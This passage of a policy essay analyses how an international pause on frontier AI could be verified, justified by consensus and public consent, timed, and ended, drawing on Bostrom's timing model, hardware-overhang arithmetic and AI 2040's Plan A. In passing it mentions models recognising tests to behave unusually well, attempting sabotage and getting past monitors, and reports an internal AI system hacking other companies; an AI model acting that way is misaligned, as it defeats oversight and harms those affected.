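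A restart would make the problem worse, because a convincing safety case might have to explain a new training method that also makes models more capable. As a partial solution, each government could write secret tests and run them on the other's model at a site that both guard. Only the scores would leave the building, and both sides would watch the guards destroy the copies of the model and the tests. This would prevent the developer from training on the test questions and the testers from keeping the model. But the scores would cover only behaviour, and a model that recognised the tests might behave unusually well.

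The governments could check the rest of the safety case with the kind of trusted AI inspector that the Institute for Progress proposes for training records. Both would first have to confirm that nobody had tampered with the inspector, which is a smaller version of the original problem, but they could examine it together because it would not need to contain either country's secrets.

Governments should also agree in advance on which results would persuade them. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion to start from evidence that would convince policymakers a model is dangerous and work backwards to a practical test. Governments could design tests for safety in the same way. A government will find it harder to reject a result that it helped to specify before knowing whose model would pass.

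### Scientific consensus as a test

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in. MIRI's draft refers more narrowly to consensus about alignment methods. That narrower consensus could form without the broader one, because researchers might agree that a method works and still doubt that companies would apply it properly.

A certifier could measure consensus by surveying researchers. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A pause could end when that share fell below, say, 5%. Repeating the 2023 question would at least show a trend, but that question is about AI in general, and a certifier would need to ask about a specific method and the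 next level of capability.

The choice of respondents could decide the result. Suppose the rule requires agreement from 80% of 1,000 researchers, of whom 700 work in the United States and 300 in China. If 665 of the Americans and 135 of the Chinese agree, the survey reaches 80% even though most of the Chinese researchers disagree. China's government would probably not accept that as a consensus. A better rule would require 80% in each country, and separately among researchers who don't work for AI companies, since companies could otherwise change the result by hiring. Each added group would make the rule harder to satisfy. The organisers would also have to fix the list of respondents before the survey.

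A scientific assessment can check the reasons behind opinions, whereas a survey only counts them. It could build on the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, to which experts from 33 countries contributed, and on the independent scientific panel on AI that UN members have committed to. Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis, cited by Scholefield and colleagues, recommend producing several complementary reports with different contributors. If an American-led panel and a Chinese-led panel separately found that a method worked, neither government could easily blame the finding on the other.

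Someone would still have to declare that the consensus existed. The panel that wrote the assessment is the natural choice, as long as it doesn't have to be unanimous. Otherwise a single member could block the declaration, and governments would compete to get that member appointed. The panel could publish its dissents and declare a consensus if at least nine-tenths of its members agreed and no dissenter had identified an untested way for the method to fail. The second condition matters because a good counterexample should outweigh the majority's agreement, even if only one researcher has thought of it.

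### Public consent as a test

Polls are the cheapest measure of public consent. PauseAI cites surveys in which 64% to 69% of Americans supported a pause, but support for starting one doesn't show what would persuade the same people to end it. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so if resuming required 50% support and the poll found 52%, the certifier could not be sure that the public had agreed. Requiring two polls several months apart, each clearly above the threshold, would reduce that uncertainty and guard against a brief shift in opinion.

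Legislatures could vote instead, which would give the decision legal force and make particular politicians accountable for it. MIRI's draft has no such step. An amendment takes effect as soon as the American and Chinese members of the council agree, so two officials could end the halt for every country in the coalition without a vote in any legislature. The agreement could require each country to approve a higher limit the same way it approved joining. This would be a stronger check in the United States than in China, where the legislature in practice passes what the leadership proposes.

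International consent needs a voting rule too. If the public in every member country had to agree, the most fearful country could keep the pause in place forever, as G did in the example. Counting everyone in the world equally would give a few populous countries most of the influence. Requiring consent only in the two leading countries would be easiest to organise, but people elsewhere would bear much of the risk without a say.

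Early in the pause, governments could use polls, citizens' assemblies and parliaments to set a limit on acceptable risk. The expert panel would later declare whether the next training run was within that limit. A government that wanted a different limit by then would have to go back to its public for one.

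## How long to pause and how to restart

Once the public has decided how much risk it will accept, experts can judge whether the next training run is within that limit. But a sensible limit depends on how fast the work is reducing the risk and on what people lose by waiting. If researchers could halve the remaining risk in a month, it might make sense to wait even with the risk already down to 1%. A 1% limit, though, could make the pause permanent if researchers ran out of ideas at 3%.

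### When another year stops being worth it

A pause should continue while another year of it removes more risk than the delay costs. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that resuming training today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, that every two years of work halve the risk, and that a year's delay does as much harm as one percentage point of risk. After t years,

risk = 20% × 2^(−t/2)

The work removes risk at a yearly rate of about 35% of what remains (half the natural logarithm of 2). At the start that is almost 7 points a year, well above the one point a year lost to delay. The yearly reduction falls to one point when the remaining risk is about 2.9%, after about 5.6 years, and the pause should end then. Continuing until the risk was 1% would take three more years, losing three points to delay while removing less than two points of risk.

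Changing one assumption at a time moves the answer a lot:

| Assumption changed | Length of pause | Risk at restart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 years | 2.9% |
| Delay costs 2 points a year | 3.6 years | 5.8% |
| Delay costs half a point a year | 7.6 years | 1.4% |
| Risk starts at 75% | 9.4 years | 2.9% |
| Risk halves every four years | 7.2 years | 5.8% |
| Risk halves every ten years | 4.7 years | 14.4% |
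| Work stalls for good after three years | 3 years | 7.1% |

Slower work justifies a longer pause, because there is more left to do, but only up to a point. If the work is slow enough, the pause gets shorter again because waiting achieves so little. If the work stalls completely, the rule is to restart despite a 7.1% risk of catastrophe, which many people would find appalling. But the rule is only for choosing between restarting now and restarting later. A government could also decide never to restart, which would be better if giving up more advanced AI permanently would do less harm than that risk.

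These inputs are value judgements and guesses, not measurements. How much a year's delay matters depends on what people value. Someone who cares mainly about future generations may count it as a tiny fraction of a point, while someone with an illness that AI might cure will count it as much more. The speed of safety research is a guess. Gan (2026) assumes in *Agreements Have a Clock* that a year of ordinary safety research cuts the later danger to about 36% of what it was. At that speed, the pause in the illustration would end after about three years, with the risk at 1%. But Gan chose the rate to match a judgement by the AI Futures Project, so it isn't evidence that safety research works that fast.

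How fast a company learns about safety during a pause also depends on how it uses the computing power that the pause frees. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares using all of it to serve customers with using it for safety research. In Gan's scenario, a company normally spends 50% of its computing power on capability research and 5% on safety. Half of what it learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of the amount used. If the company uses all its computing power to serve customers, it learns half as fast as usual. If it moves all the computing power for capability research to safety, it has eleven times the usual amount for safety and learns about 2.2 times as fast.

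In the illustration, using the computing power only to serve customers would mean a 7.2-year pause that ends at 5.8% risk, while moving it to safety would shorten the pause to 3.6 years and lower the risk at its end to 1.3%.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The best-known attempt to calculate the right delay is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and asks what would maximise the expected lifespan of people who are already alive. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. With it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching immediately would be better than never launching if the risk of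 killing everyone was below 97%.

Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die in the meantime. If m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after it (1/1,400), p₀ the starting risk and r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 20% and halves every two years, the formula gives a delay of about 3.2 years and a launch at 6.5% risk. This delay is shorter than the 5.6 years above because, with Bostrom's death rate, a year's delay must lower the risk by about 2.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, instead of one.

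The best length for a pause depends heavily on how people value their own futures. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case where the risk starts at 20% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. In the simplest version of the model, the best wait is eight months. Discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait to 2.6 years. If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately, and if people value each extra year of life less than the one before, the best wait is 1.1 years. When the risk is 50% and safety work achieves nothing, adding the discount rate alone changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

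Bostrom also expects safety work to go faster once artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help them. He assumes a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. Under these assumptions, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and then wait months or a few years before deploying it widely. In some of his scenarios, it's worth speeding up development to reach this period of rapid safety progress sooner.

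When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. This is an argument against any fixed wait, such as Anthropic's 14 days, unless somebody can extend it when the results are bad.

In the model, the danger begins at launch, but one of OpenAI's internal AI systems hacked other companies in July 2026 without having been launched. A pause that begins once AGI exists would leave a dangerous system in the laboratory throughout.

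The constant death rate also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day. That is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, not 2.5%. Most people alive are young enough to survive a wait of several years. Putting 0.75% into his formula lengthens the delay from 3.2 years to 6.8. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

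### What Bostrom's critics reject

Most critics object to the model's values, not its arithmetic. In the LessWrong comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argues that people want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Another complains that the model gives no weight to human extinction as long as everyone now alive does well, and that this assumption determines its conclusion in advance. Others point out that AI could bring about something worse than death, such as a few people using it to dominate everyone else permanently. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent.

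Bostrom replies that he considers counting only existing people one component of a reasonable moral view, worth studying separately, and doesn't endorse it as a complete view. His 2003 paper showed that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be justified when they lower the risk of extinction. He also accepts that better longevity medicine would make a longer wait worthwhile, since fewer people would die during it.

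Caring about humanity as a whole doesn't automatically favour a long pause, though. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the risk of launching AGI against the other dangers that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble.

Bostrom's paper is more useful for its structure than its numbers. Anyone who wants a long pause must believe that the starting risk is high, that the work will keep reducing it for years, or that delay does little harm. Supporters should say which of these they believe, because each could turn out to be wrong during the pause.

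### Pausing now or later

Supporters of a later pause expect researchers to learn more from better models and get more help from them. Bostrom adds that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to pause, because such a pause needs no enforcement and ends on its own when a rival catches up.

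A late pause leaves less room for error. *AI breakout time* argues that each model speeds up the development of its successor, so the last fifth of the progress toward dangerous capabilities will take less time than the fifth before it. A cheater would therefore need less time to reach those capabilities if the pause started later.

In Gan's scenario, without any slowdown, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, and it covers the second half of that distance in the last three months. A government aiming for the midpoint would have to stop development at about month 15. Three months earlier, AI would be only about 29% of the way, and three months later it would already have surpassed human scientists in every field.

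Governments may also lose the ability to pause. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that AI chips are spreading through smuggling and ordinary trade, that developers are learning to train large models on scattered computers, and that companies are automating AI research. Nobody knows how far these trends can go before a pause becomes impossible, so governments could find out too late.

The size of the lead is also disputed. A leader that stops may have more time than its lead suggests, because a follower has less to copy. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, expect that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, whose companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. Gan's scenario assumes that a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, a figure taken from the AI Futures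 Project. For this to hold in the model, about 81% of the follower's progress would initially have to come from the leader's work. If China's own research accounts for more of its progress than the model implies, an American pause would use up the lead much sooner.

Work on security and verification doesn't have to wait for better models. A sensible plan would therefore start that work now and set the trigger for a pause well before a pause becomes essential, even though this would probably stop development a little too soon.

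### Hardware overhang and how to release it

Ending a pause can be dangerous even if the work has gone well. Suppose a pause lasts two years. If installed computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, developers will have 16 times as much when the pause ends. If better algorithms also cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, the same hardware will be nine times as effective. The next training run could then have 144 times the effective computing power of the largest run permitted when the pause began.

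Without the pause, developers would have made the same progress over several generations of models, and users, regulators and attackers would have found out what each one could do. After the pause, a developer could make that progress in a single training run. The numbers could be lower, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train with them. A reader of AI Impacts points out that many technologies never develop an overhang, because progress depends on research into the technology itself. AI may be an exception, because computing power gets cheaper whether or not anyone is training frontier models.

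Restarting under the old limit would still permit a jump in capability, because after two years of better algorithms, a run with one unit of computing power would achieve what previously took nine. Regulators who wanted to restart where they had stopped would therefore have to lower the limit to a ninth of a unit. They could then raise it in steps, each allowing about three times as much effective computing power as the last.

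Dividing one large gain in capability into five small ones reduces the total danger of training only if safety knowledge improves between steps. Gan separates the danger of training a stronger model, which builds up with each gain in capability, from the danger of having a model in use, which builds up each month.

Each step should therefore include a test that could stop the next one. Before training, the developer could predict how often the new model would recognise tests, attempt sabotage and get past the monitors. Outside evaluators would measure these rates after training. If the predictions were roughly right, regulators would raise the limit. If the model behaved much worse than predicted, they would keep the limit where it was until the developer could explain why, and might lower it.

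Restarting in steps works much better if governments limit hardware as well as training. If each step takes six months, the effective limit grows ninefold a year, but chips and algorithms together improve twelvefold a year. After five steps, or two and a half years, the gap between what developers may do and what they could do has grown from 144 times to almost 300 times. If the agreement collapsed then, the jump would be bigger than if the pause had simply ended.

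Now suppose governments freeze the stock of chips when the pause begins and keep it frozen during the restart. Only algorithms improve, so the gap is ninefold after two years. The limit catches up after four more steps, which take two years, and regulators can then let chip production resume gradually.

Chip factories are easier to find than data centres, which is the main argument of *We need a hardware moratorium now*. Supporters of a much longer halt want to control chips, training and algorithm research together, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* from If Anyone Builds It. Algorithm research is the hardest of the three to control because it can be done without a factory.

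### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a plan that relies mostly on hardware. Chipmakers would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which can run existing models efficiently but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers told Nautilus that manufacturers could also build the chips to run only models that had met safety standards.

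In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, three of the researchers write that governments would count existing chips and phase them out as production of inference-only chips increased, so that nobody could use the old stock in a renewed race. Until then, inspectors would have to verify that the old chips were not training frontier models. Control of new chips is plausible because one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

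The pause could last a decade or more. The researchers study a pause by both the United States and China, although they think the United States could pause alone for a while to encourage China to join.

The plan offers two uses for those years. People would keep getting the economic benefits of existing models without the disruption that more powerful ones might cause. And scientists could use training-capable chips for declared, transparent research in internationally governed "scientific preserves". Alignment training would eventually have to happen there, so whoever allocates time on the preserves would largely decide which safety research happens during the pause. They would also have to stop safety projects from producing better ways to train frontier models.

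Some of the new chips could have an approved model's weights built into them. Such chips exist, but they make little commercial sense because companies replace their models so often. A long pause would remove that problem, but if researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in the model, they could not correct it by retraining. Somebody would have to replace the chips or block the flaw with outside safeguards.

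The Mint article gives a possible length for the pause but no test for ending it. The length depends partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient, since training that needs fewer chips is easier to hide. OpenAI probably used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. If the number needed fell to a third each year, about 400 would be enough after five years and fewer than two after ten. That rate is unlikely to last when few people have chips to experiment on. If efficiency improved by 50% each year instead, a cheater would still need about 1,700 chips after ten years.

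This limits how long governments can enforce the pause, but has nothing to do with whether the safety work is finished. Governments would still need an exit condition, ideally one that researchers in the preserves could meet before enforcement became too difficult.

The hardwired pause does have an advantage at the restart. Developers couldn't train on the inference-only chips they had accumulated, so most of the hardware overhang would disappear. They would have to order new chips, which governments could release in steps. The overhang in algorithms would remain. The researchers also warn that governments may lose patience, that an incomplete count of old chips could undermine the pause, and that the companies with approved models could become monopolists.

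### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, lets development continue for longer before stopping it. The group calls it Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened.

In Gan's summary of the schedule, the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race. AI keeps improving until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts, and frontier development then pauses for five years. During the pause, each country declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and training takes place only in audited clusters. Each government can see what the other's scientists are doing, and both can use the safety results. Frontier development restarts in 2040.

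The plan tries to get the benefits of both early and late pauses. Governments agree to the pause years before it starts, which gives them time to make verification work, and researchers spend it working with models about as good as the best human scientists. The drawback is a delay of about ten years. If each year of delay must lower risk by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile, the whole delay must lower it by more than ten. A reduction that large is easy to believe if the risk of catastrophe is 75%, the figure the AI Futures Project uses in a worked example, but impossible if the risk is 5%.

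Gan doubts that an agreement like this will last by itself. If computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumes research later can reach the frozen frontier in less time. In Gan's example, a country that is six months behind needs 12 months to reach the frontier if it resumes at the start of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it resumes two years later. The other country then has less time to respond, so it needs more monitoring to deter cheating. Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, which happens 18.9 months into the pause, the monitoring costs more than at least one of the countries gains from cooperating.

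| Terms of the agreement | How long both countries gain from cooperating |
|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | 18.9 months |
| Both countries also do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Not at all |
| Pause planned in Plan A | 60 months |

The table shows that a five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating or slower growth in computing power. Limits on chip production are the most direct way to slow that growth. Gan's numbers are illustrative, so the table doesn't show that Plan A would fail in its second year.

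Such limits can go too far, because a secret stock of chips matters more when fewer declared chips remain. If the world has ten million declared training chips, a secret stock of 100,000 is only 1% of the total and gives its owner little advantage. If governments phase out nearly all the declared chips, as the hardwired pause would, the same stock could be the largest training cluster in the world. Governments would therefore need to be much surer of their count before dismantling existing chips than before freezing production.
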